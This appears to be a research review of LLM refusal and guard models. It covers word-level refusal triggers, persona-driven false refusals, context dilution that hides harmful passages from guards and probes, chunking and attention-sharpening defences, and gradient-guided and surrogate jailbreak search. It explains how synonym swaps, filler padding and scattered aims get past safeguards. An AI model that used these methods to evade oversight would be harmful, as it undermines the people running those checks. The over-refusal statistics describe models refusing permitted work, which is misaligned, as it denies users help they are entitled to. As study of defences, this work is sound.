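Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal. "Fear" is their metaphor for the size of that push. They studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and developed the method on Qwen3.5 4B.

They first needed a direction to measure along. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with a harmful word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the hidden states in a late layer at the last two tokens before the reply. They then subtracted the neutral version's hidden states from the harmful version's, which removed the effect of adding any word, and averaged the differences to get the direction.

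Adding this direction to the hidden states at one and a half times its natural size raised refusals by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. For prompts with an added harmful word, subtracting the same amount lowered refusals by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of equal size had almost no effect.

To score the vocabulary, they added each of 71,583 words to the end of 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B tends to refuse:

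score of a word = average of (projection with the word − projection without it) ÷ standard deviation

A score of 1 means the projection shifted by one standard deviation, which is how much it normally varies across prompts of this kind.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest as triggers. "Hack" was at the 99th percentile, "gun" at the 98th and "bomb" at the 97th. Words that name a style of writing, such as "poetic", "whimsical" and "sardonic", ranked lowest. Words that the researchers had expected to lower refusals, including educational and professional terms, didn't.

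However, the ranking depends on the prompts. On 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile and "gun" to the 65th. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Scores ran from −3.8 to 1.1 on prompts that the model already tended to refuse, whereas on the ordinary prompts the highest score was 2.5 and few words scored below zero. A word's score therefore applies only to the kind of prompt on which it was measured.

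### How well the scores predict refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on 64 new prompts, 32 harmful and 32 harmless, that Qwen3.5 4B refused about half the time. They added 40 words from across the ranking and collected 20 replies to each version. Words from the top 1 percent of the ranking raised refusals by 37 percentage points on average, and words from the bottom 1 percent lowered them by 17. The rank correlation between score and change in refusal was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

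These are strong results, but the test favoured the scores in two ways. The researchers deliberately included many words from the two extremes, which are easier to rank than the words in between. They also chose prompts near the decision boundary, where a small push has the most effect.

Adding a word can also change what a prompt asks for. When the researchers added ten high-scoring words to ordinary prompts, refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words, but in 98.6 percent of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A model given "poetic" tended to answer in verse or another poetic style. If a question about pruning ends with a slur, a different reply may be reasonable, so these tests alone can't establish that a boundary is fragile.

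Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test. In harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring content word with a low-scoring synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 percentage points across the eight models, based on ten replies per prompt. Replacing a word that scored near zero lowered refusals by only 1 to 5 points. A random harmless synonym worked nearly as well as the lowest-scoring one, so the scores are more useful for finding the word to replace than for choosing its replacement.

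The synonyms often changed the meaning, though. Of two language models not used for the rewriting, one classified only 33 percent of these substitutions as the same request, and the other 53 percent. For the pairs that both classified as the same, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that vocabulary affects refusal even when the meaning stays the same, although no people checked this.

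In harmful prompts, a similar substitution lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points counting only the pairs that both judges accepted. The share of replies that another model classed as harmful rose by at most 4 points. Evidently, many of the replies that no longer refused outright still gave little harmful help.

### Harmful content and alarming words

Refusal might be little more than keyword matching. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B using harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without alarming words, for four groups of 120 prompts. The alarming words came from a fixed list covering subjects such as violence, drugs and hacking.

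| Prompts | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% refused | 100% refused |
| Harmless | 59% refused | 8% refused |

Kwon summarised the results with a logistic regression:

log(odds of refusal) = constant + 5.12 × harmful + 2.20 × alarming

Each variable is 1 if the prompt has the property and 0 if not. The *odds* are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal, so a 10 percent refusal rate has odds of 1 to 9. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the number that multiplies the odds. Alarming words multiply the odds by e^2.20, or about 9, which would raise a 10 percent refusal rate to 50 percent. Harmful content multiplies them by e^5.12, or about 167, which would raise it to 95 percent.

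The exact size of the larger coefficient means little. The model refused every harmful prompt, so the regression's fit would keep improving as that coefficient grew. The finite value of 5.12 probably reflects a penalty on large coefficients, which many statistical programs apply by default. Alarming words also couldn't raise the refusal rate for these prompts, because it was already 100 percent.

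Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, a model that refuses less. It refused 66 percent of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59 percent of harmful prompts without them, and 12 percent of harmless prompts with them. Harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 (coefficient 2.83), and alarming words multiplied them by about 1.7 (coefficient 0.55). The gap between 66 and 59 percent could easily be due to chance if these groups also had 120 prompts each.

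All the harmful prompts came from one public collection, and the two harmless groups each came from another. This difference in sources could have affected both coefficients. Part of the apparent effect of harm could reflect the style of the harmful prompts' collection. Kwon makes the same point about the harmless prompts and treats the effect of alarming words on them as an upper bound.

Even so, the results rule out the simplest form of keyword matching, in which a model refuses every prompt with a listed word and no others. Qwen refused all the harmful prompts without a listed word, and it answered 41 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. It could still have learnt to refuse other words, because the list was incomplete. One of the harmful prompts counted as free of alarming words asked how to "destroy" someone's car, and another mentioned insider trading.

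Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that context matters. In pairs of XSTest prompts that share the word "kill", one harmless and one harmful, the projection onto their direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. The best reading of both studies is that the model's decision depends on both individual words and the content of the prompt. A single word rarely changes the outcome when the content is clearly harmful or harmless, but it can when the prompt is near the boundary.

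### Personas and false refusals

Words that describe a person can also act as triggers. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to label texts as each of 15 personas would, using nine wordings of the instructions. The personas were based on gender, race, religion and disability. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was a false one.

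In the researchers' analysis, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona, which mattered more than the wording of the instructions. On the offensiveness questions, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent and Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Models refused an average of 1.4 percent of the logic questions, 5.6 percent of the politeness questions and 14.7 percent of the offensiveness questions.

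Some personas still produced many more refusals than others. Across the politeness and offensiveness tasks, models refused an average of 14.7 percent of requests that mentioned a Black person and 12.3 percent of those that mentioned a White person, compared with 4.3 percent for a man and 4.2 percent for an able-bodied person. In the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B refused 17 percent of requests with a persona and none without one. The same personas rarely led to refusals in the logic task. Identity words therefore seem to trigger refusals mainly when the task is sensitive.

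Some of these refusals may be scoring errors. The researchers searched for stock phrases at the start of each reply, including "no," and "no.". A model asked whether a certain person would find a text offensive could correctly begin its answer with "No". This might also help explain why refusals were more common when the instructions allowed a free reply than when they demanded only a label.

The study tested models from 2023 and 2024. Refusals had almost disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models tested, but Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often current systems refuse because of a persona, but it shows that a tester who tried only one model or one task could badly misjudge the effect.

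### What false refusals tell an outsider

An outsider can study false refusals without sending anything harmful or judging whether a reply is dangerous. If the garden centre's assistant refuses "How do I kill the greenfly on my basil?" but answers when "kill" becomes "get rid of", she has found a word that affects the decision. Calculating the scores requires activations, but Zhang and colleagues point out that word swaps need only sampled replies, so they also work on closed models.

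Trigger words found by testing harmless requests may also affect harmful ones, because the same kind of substitution lowered refusals of both in all eight models. Some correct refusals may therefore depend on a word that also causes false ones, and would fail if an attacker reworded the request. But a false refusal doesn't show how many correct refusals depend on that word. It shows that one harmless request is on the wrong side of the boundary, while most harmful requests may be far enough inside that changing a single word would not get them answered. The false refusal may also be deliberate, since some operators choose to over-block certain topics.

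Findings from one model may not apply to another. Zhang and colleagues ranked words for eight models, and the rankings for the other seven correlated with the ranking for Qwen3.5 4B at 0.36 to 0.76. Some of the sensitivity is shared, since 60 words were in the top 1 percent for all eight models. However, they tested no closed models.

### When removing a trigger helps or harms safety

Developers want to remove refusal triggers to reduce false refusals. Whether this makes a model less safe depends on how many of its correct refusals relied on those words. Suppose a system refuses whenever *harm* + 0.5 × *alarming word* is above 0.8. In the table, *harm* is again the system's internal estimate, and the scores are invented.

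| Request | Harm | Alarming word | Original rule | Word ignored, limit 0.8 | Word ignored, limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the greenfly on basil | 0.4 | 1 | Refuse (error) | Answer | Answer |
| Harmful request | 0.7 | 1 | Refuse | Answer (error) | Refuse |
| Same harmful request with a synonym | 0.7 | 0 | Answer (error) | Answer (error) | Refuse |

If the system ignores the word, it handles the greenfly question correctly but lets through the harmful request in the second row, because the word had been making up for an estimate of harm that was too low. Lowering the limit as well corrects all three results. This works only because the system's harm estimates already rank the requests in the right order, which the scores from the garden centre's topic filter did not.

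Xue and colleagues tried to remove triggers through training. They trained the model to answer the harmless parts of harmful requests, so that the same objects and actions would appear with both answers and refusals. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from a public dataset, again using the modified Llama 3 8B. They scored the replies by automatically searching for refusal phrases, apparently with one try per request.

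| Training | Everyday requests refused | Database tasks refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and general instructions | 57.2% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and harmless remains | 21.1% | 5.4% | 8.0% |

The remains removed most of the false refusals caused by safety training, especially for database tasks, where words such as "inject" and "drop" have ordinary technical meanings. They also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1.4 to 8 percent, although the phrase search may have counted some harmless replies as harmful answers. With rewrites less similar to the harmful requests, the model answered around 4 percent of harmful requests but refused 55 to 60 percent of everyday ones. The remains didn't eliminate the trade-off, but they balanced it much better than the general instructions did.

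Zhang and colleagues instead tried changing the activations of Qwen3.5 4B by subtracting their direction at increasing strengths. At the strongest setting, refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 88.6 to about 67 percent, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 98.6 to 94.5 percent, a loss of about 27 refusals across 655 harmful prompts. Most of the lost refusals were thus false ones, but the model still refused two thirds of the harmless prompts, so this direction accounts for only part of the problem.

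## Can surrounding text hide a concept from the model?

A prober can leave every word of a request unchanged and alter only the text around it. If the relevant passage has |x| words and the whole input has L, the passage makes up a share

s = |x| / L

of the input. *Context dilution* is the weakening of a decision as s falls.

Suppose the garden centre's topic filter, which refuses anything that scores below 0.5, works by scoring each word and averaging the results. The words of a question about tyre pressure average 0.2, and ordinary garden talk averages 0.9. A message that mixes the two scores

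0.2 × s + 0.9 × (1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.7s

The tyre question scores 0.2 on its own, and the filter refuses it. If a customer puts the same question at the end of a letter about her roses, so that it makes up half of the letter, the score rises to 0.55 and the filter lets the message through. The boundary is fragile because the text about roses changes the filter's decision even though she is still asking about tyres.

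Few guard models average word scores this crudely, but every transformer takes weighted averages over its input when it computes attention.

### How attention thins out in a long input

The attention update in each layer comes from many *attention heads*. A head gives every token it can draw on a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' information using those shares:

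share of a token = e^(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ temperature) over all tokens

This temperature is internal to the model and separate from the sampling temperature. Suppose it is 1, and a head gives one relevant token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The relevant token then has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each of the others has a weight of 1.

| Other tokens | Calculation | Relevant token's share of attention |
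|---|---|---|
| 250 | 148 ÷ (148 + 250) | 37% |
| 4,000 | 148 ÷ (148 + 4,000) | 3.6% |
| 32,000 | 148 ÷ (148 + 32,000) | 0.5% |

The head still gives the relevant token far more attention than any other single token, but the others are so numerous that together they receive most of it. If 128 copies of the relevant token were spread among the 32,000 others, the copies' combined share of attention would again be 37 percent. In this toy example, how much attention the relevant text loses depends on its proportion of the whole text, whatever the length.

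Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this must happen eventually. If the *spread* is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, then with n tokens no single token can get a share larger than

e^(spread ÷ temperature) ÷ n

For a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, the spread has a limit, so every share shrinks towards zero as n grows. The researchers also gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8, so a score of 5 is realistic for the toy.

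However, the spread varied widely between heads, from 2.3 to 14.8 in the smaller model. A token that leads all the others by 14.8 would keep about 99 percent of the attention among 32,000 tokens. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a safety decision will fail at the lengths people use, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Guard models on long inputs

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Each contained one passage, labelled safe or unsafe, from a public safety test set, surrounded by neutral Wikipedia text. They first removed any Wikipedia text that a group of guards flagged, so only the passage should have triggered a warning.

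Neutral filler lowers the harmful passage's share of the input but also makes the input longer, and a guard might perform worse on longer inputs whatever they contain. As a control, Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful passage until it had as many words as the padded input, so all of the text was harmful.

| Input | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
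| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the two effects are additive, length accounts for about a third of the fall and dilution for the rest. The control may understate the effect of length because it repeats the passage, so a guard that misses one copy has many more chances to detect another. Even so, the two kinds of input differ by 42 points at the greatest length, which is good evidence that dilution causes much of the fall.

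The guards lost accuracy mostly on harmful passages, which they more often labelled safe. The share of safe passages they labelled safe changed by only 1.3 points on average. A few guards also stopped producing usable labels. At the greatest length, 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as wrong. An operator could block such inputs, which would catch some harmful passages but also stop harmless ones.

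The averages hide large differences between guards. The table gives the percentage of harmful passages detected in neutral text.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64.4 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 78.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 |
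| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Detection rose at some longer input lengths for three guards, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. NemotronGuard V2 recovered from 17.1 to 25.1 percent between 4,096 and 32,768 words, and NemotronGuard V3 and LlamaGuard 4 each rose slightly at the end of the range. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points over the whole range, so severe dilution isn't inevitable at these lengths. It was the largest guard tested, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size was the reason.

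Guards also detected harmful passages more often at the beginning or end of an input than in the middle, and the difference reached 31 points for prompts of 16,384 words. Filler on the same topic as the passage reduced detection slightly less than random filler did. Detection also fell when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of English Wikipedia text, with average drops of 33 to 41 points across six guards.

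### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside those six guards to see whether attention explained why they missed the passages. They traced the effect in three stages, measuring at the last token of the input, where a guard computes its verdict.

1. **Attention.** They added up the attention that the last token gave to the harmful passage. Between the shortest and longest inputs, it fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.
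2. **Decision score.** They subtracted the guard's score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe". This margin shrank in all six guards, and in several it often fell below zero, where the verdict becomes "safe".
3. **Verdict.** Detection fell along with the margin.

Attention fell much less than in the toy, where the relevant token's share dropped by a factor of 80. Real guards evidently have some heads that keep attending to the passage. The top 5 percent of heads accounted for 28 to 52 percent of the attention the passage received. Most of these heads already existed in the general models that developers turned into guards, and guard training strengthened them.

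Attention, margin and detection were also correlated after Chen and colleagues controlled for length. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and detection. But the 48 points come from only six models, and something else could drive all three measurements, as the researchers acknowledge.

The researchers tested the chain more directly with two interventions, using inputs of 8,192 words or more. In the first, they hid part of the input from the guard.

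| What the guard could attend to | Inputs labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| The whole input | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| The same amount of neutral text, without the passage | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler restored most of the lost detection, with the same six guards averaging about 79 percent at 256 words. Keeping an equally short piece of filler instead reduced detection, so the benefit came from the larger share of harmful text, not from having less to process. In the last row, the guards labelled almost a quarter of inputs unsafe without access to the passage, so some of the detections in the first row may have had little to do with the passage.

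In the second intervention, the researchers multiplied the last token's attention to the passage in the top heads only. Multiplying it by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The top heads therefore help, but account for only part of the loss. The last token also depends on what earlier tokens gathered from the passage, which the intervention did not change.

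When the researchers repeated the passage instead of adding filler, the margin stayed steady or rose in most of the six guards, yet average detection across all 13 models still fell by 17.9 points. Some guards must therefore have failed on long inputs for a reason outside the chain, such as exceeding the lengths they were trained on.

### The same weakness in other detectors

Activation probes offer separate evidence of dilution. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

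A probe calculates a score at each token and must combine these into one decision. The method of combining them made an enormous difference.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
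| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Like the garden centre's filter, the plain average failed because harmless tokens diluted the score. Taking the maximum avoids this because harmless tokens can't lower the highest score. But each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, and one version of the maximum flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest average kept both misses and false alarms low. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

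General chat models have a similar problem when used as moderators. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three open models on numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences, asking which ones were harmful. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones made the models miss more of the harmful ones. Harmless sentences also made up a larger share of those the models flagged, but this would happen even if their error rates stayed constant, because there were more harmless sentences to flag by mistake. The models still estimated the overall proportion of harmful sentences fairly well, so they detected some harm even when they couldn't identify which sentences contained it.

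### Models that refuse

A guard only judges a request, so filler that hides a harmful request from it lets the request through. A chat model also has to act on the request. If filler hides the request from the chat model, the model may not refuse, but it can't carry out the request either.

*Agents* are models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as web search. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four of them on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks with simulated tools, and padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The effect depended on the model:

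- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 percent with the most padding.
- **Grok 4 Fast** started at about 80 percent and refused less as the padding grew. The study's abstract puts the final figure at about 10 percent, but its results section says the rate only halved.
- **GPT-5** refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.
- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less with moderate padding, then more as it approached its maximum input length.

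The padding also made the agents less capable. With 200,000 tokens of it, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it more useful to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals had little to do with safety training. An agent that can no longer follow its task might well decline it. A tester therefore needs to run matching harmless tasks with the same padding to interpret a change in refusals.

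The researchers tested models from 2025 and reached most of them through an intermediary that may have applied its own filters. The results show that longer inputs do not always weaken refusal, but they are weak evidence about any current model.

### Aims that no single passage states

A harmful aim can also be hard to detect when no single part of the text states it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same 100 harmful requests to 15 models. In one, a single passage stated the full request. In the other, several passages each held part of the request, and the model had to combine them to infer it. The final instruction was neutral in both cases.

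The table gives the average share of requests that the models didn't fulfil.

| Presentation | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated in one passage | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim inferred from several passages | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Dilution can explain only a small part of this gap. Most of it was already there without filler, when nearly all of the input was relevant. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered the figure for inferred aims by another 13 points.

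When a single passage stated the request, 64,000 tokens of filler made little difference to safety scores on average, whereas the performance of many guard models collapsed. However, the scores count any reply that doesn't fully achieve the harmful aim as safe, so a model that overlooked the request or answered it badly would score as well as one that refused. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception to the average, and its score fell from 100 to 55 percent even with the aim stated in full.

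To check whether the models could infer an aim from scattered passages, Fu and colleagues built harmless requests in the same way as the harmful ones. One open model, GPT-oss-20b, worked out the aim in 95 to 100 percent of the harmless cases, yet it fulfilled 60 percent of the hardest kind of harmful request at 64,000 tokens. The model could evidently combine scattered information, so poor reading can't explain its failures to refuse.

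The model's written reasoning suggests where it failed. With little reasoning and 16,000 tokens of text, the model combined the passages but didn't identify the result as harmful in 73 percent of cases. In another 20 percent, it noted the danger but complied. With more reasoning, these rates fell to 13 and 10 percent. Here too, then, a model can fail to recognise harm, or recognise it and still comply, although written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what a model computes.

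More reasoning also helped the larger GPT-oss-120b. At 64,000 tokens, it left 12 percent of harmful requests unfulfilled at the lowest reasoning setting and 63 percent at the highest, but the extra reasoning makes each reply more expensive. One method of extra safety training raised the share of inferred aims that a small reasoning model left unfulfilled from 34 to 82 percent, but it also raised the model's false refusals on XSTest from 1.6 to 41.2 percent.

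### Checking the text in pieces

The simplest defence against dilution is *chunked detection*, in which an operator splits a long input into pieces of W words, sends each piece to the guard separately, and blocks the input if the guard flags any of them. A harmful passage of 100 words makes up 0.3 percent of a 32,768-word input, but 39 percent of a 256-word piece that contains all of it. The operator needs only black-box access to the guard.

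The drawback is that checking more pieces creates more chances for a false alarm, just as repeated tries give an attacker more chances to succeed. If the guard wrongly flags 1 percent of safe pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 128 safe pieces 72 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues measured the following false alarm rates, averaged over six guards.

| Length of safe input | 64-word pieces | 256-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
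|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

The safe passages came from safety test sets, some of which contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so rates on ordinary traffic could be lower. They could also be higher, because the researchers had already removed filler that guards flagged, and an operator can't remove such text from a customer's document.

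Chen and colleagues mainly judged the defence by its *F1 score*, which combines the share of harmful passages that the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. For the longest inputs, splitting the text into 256-word pieces raised the average score from 40.2 to 78.1. But a guard that flagged everything would score about 73, because 58 percent of the test inputs were harmful. The figures imply that with chunking, the guard caught roughly 85 percent of the harmful passages and also flagged 45 percent of the safe inputs. This is a real improvement in detection, but few operators could accept so many false alarms.

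The researchers reduced the problem by choosing the size of the pieces according to the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. Across all lengths, this version raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised false alarms from 16.9 to 29.4 percent. It processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check. The benefit depended on the guard. PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs fairly well, gained nothing on average across five test sets.

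Chunking also assumes that at least one piece looks harmful by itself. Suppose a customer writes to the garden centre about the van that carries her compost, describes her roses for several pages, and ends with "What pressure should I pump it to?" A filter that checks only the last piece could reasonably classify this as a question about a garden sprayer, because the van is mentioned only on the first page. Overlapping the pieces would help when a cut splits a sentence, but not when two related sentences are several pages apart.

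The inferred aims in Fu and colleagues' study have this structure, since no single passage contains the whole request. Some passages might still contain enough suspicious detail for a guard to flag. *LongGuard* can't show how often this happens, because each of its harmful passages was complete in itself.

Kramár and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing their 10-token window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the full text. Both missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. When the harmful purpose emerged gradually over a conversation, the probe missed 26.3 percent and Flash missed 13.5 percent. Flash also wrongly flagged 19.7 percent of the harmless conversations, compared with the probe's 11.5 percent, so part of its advantage came from flagging more readily. The results are still consistent with the idea that a detector that examines only small windows loses meaning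 that builds up across them. An operator can check the whole input as well as its pieces, but the whole-input check is again open to dilution.

### Sharpening attention

*Attention sharpening* changes the guard and leaves the input whole. Lowering the temperature inside an attention head widens the differences between its scores. In the toy example, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the relevant token's score to 10, which raises its weight to about 22,000 and its share of attention among 32,000 other tokens from 0.5 to 41 percent.

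Sharpening a head's attention works only if the head already gives the relevant token one of the highest scores. If an irrelevant token scores one point higher than the relevant one, it gets 2.7 times the weight, and halving the temperature increases that to 7.4 times. Chen and colleagues therefore sharpened only the 1 to 10 percent of heads that had most consistently favoured harmful passages over filler. They chose the heads and temperatures on one part of their data and tested them on another.

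Averaged over all lengths, sharpening raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 76.4, about two thirds of the gain from chunking. False alarms rose less, from 16.9 to 21.9 percent, and sharpening took 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computation as a single check. Sharpening helped less on the longest inputs, where the best single setting scored 56.2, compared with 78.1 for chunking. On 256-word inputs, the strongest setting was too strong and lowered the score from 82.7 to 79.0.

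*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains why no single attention temperature suits every input length. With too little sharpening, the leading tokens become hard to tell apart as the input grows, and with too much, nearly all the attention goes to one token. The right amount depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest. In the toy example, keeping the relevant token's share of attention at 37 percent among 32,000 others requires multiplying all the scores by about 2. Some general models, including versions of Qwen, already increase this multiplier with length. Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen's rule wasn't the best for predicting very long texts, but they didn't test safety decisions.

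A more basic remedy replaces the formula that turns scores into shares. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of formulas that can give low-scoring tokens a share of exactly zero. Extra filler then takes no share from the relevant tokens, as long as its scores stay below the cutoff. This would require redesigning the guard, whereas sharpening adjusts an existing one. Both remedies need white-box access, so an operator who rents a closed guard model can use chunking but not these two.

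## What does access to the internals add to prompting?

White-box access lets attackers, auditors and the operators of guard models calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to matter. But searches that use this access tend to find different failures from the ones people find by rewording prompts, and they aren't always more successful.

| Question | Search by prompting | Search using the internals |
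|---|---|---|
| What does one try reveal? | At most one bit, if the prober records only refusal or answer | An estimated effect for every one-word change |
| What does it cost? | Queries, which an operator can count and limit | Computation, and first getting hold of the weights |
| Do the failures read as natural text? | Usually | Often not, unless the search demands it |
| Do they carry over to other models? | Some do very well, others not at all | Unevenly, and often poorly to newer closed models |
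| Do they explain the cause? | They can show which wording matters | They can show which internal signal failed, if an intervention confirms it |

### Gradient-guided search

A gradient gives the effect of small changes in the numbers that represent a prompt, so a researcher can use it to estimate the effect of replacing a word:

estimated change = gradient · (numbers for the new word − numbers for the old word)

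Suppose the garden centre's topic filter represents each word by two numbers, and "haircut" is (1, 4). The filter gave the haircut question a score of 0.41, and the gradient of the score at that word is (0.10, −0.02). If "trim" is (2, 3), the difference between the two words is (1, −1), so replacing "haircut" with "trim" should raise the score by 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, to 0.53. If "shave" is (1, 5), using it instead of "haircut" should lower the score by 0.02.

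A single gradient calculation can estimate the effect of every such swap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the nine-word question has about 900,000 one-word variants, and a grey-box prober would need a separate query to learn the score of each. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a word is a large one. *Gradient-guided search* therefore uses them only to choose promising replacements, which it then tests on the model. A search for jailbreaks works the same way, but looks for replacements that make a compliant reply more likely.

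### How much a single reply reveals

A black-box prober learns much less from each try. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, the average information in one refusal or answer is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A prompt on the boundary, with *p* at one half, can yield a full bit. A prompt that the model refuses 99 percent of the time yields at most 0.08 bits, so most queries far from the boundary tell the prober almost nothing.

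*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) connects this information to the number of queries an attacker needs:

minimum number of queries = log₂(1/ε) ÷ bits leaked per query

Here ε is the error rate the attacker will accept. According to the paper, revealing token probabilities or the model's written reasoning adds about 0.5 bits of information per query and cuts the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens.

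An extra half a bit per reply can make that much difference only if the plain reply leaks very little. With ε at 0.01, an attacker needs 6.6 bits. If each reply leaks 0.005 bits, that takes at least 1,300 queries, and adding 0.5 bits per reply reduces the minimum to 13. If each reply already leaked 0.5 bits, the same addition would only halve the number. The formula gives a lower limit, so a real attacker may need many more queries. Written reasoning is ordinary text, so a black-box attacker can sometimes get the extra signal without seeing the internals.

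### Failures that gradients miss

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to one prompt, but many useful rewordings are larger. A person can change "Explain how to prune an apple tree" to "If someone wanted to prune an apple tree, how would they do it?" in one step. A search that swaps single words would have to pass through several ungrammatical versions, and if none of them scores better than the original, it gets no signal to continue in that direction.

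The search also depends on the reply it aims for. The standard method tries to make the model begin its reply with a fixed, agreeable phrase, so a prompt that gets a full answer with a different opening may look like a failure.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* accepts that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, but argues that the two kinds find different failures. Gradient-guided searches often produce nonsense strings that a person would be very unlikely to think of, but they may never find a natural sentence that also prevents a refusal. Testers can also use the result of one kind of search as the starting point for the other.

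Finally, the attacker can compute gradients only through the parts of the system whose internals she can access. If she has the model's weights but not the guard model's, her search may produce a string that the model would answer but the guard blocks.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker without access to a closed model's weights can search for attacks on an open model, called a *surrogate*, and then try them on the closed one. An attack that works on both models *transfers*. This can happen because models trained on similar text may develop similar weaknesses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reported that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had come from surrogates.

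Transferring attacks between models seems to have become harder. Luo and Han compared readable prompt templates with strings found by gradient-guided searches on surrogate models. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Prompt | Tries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
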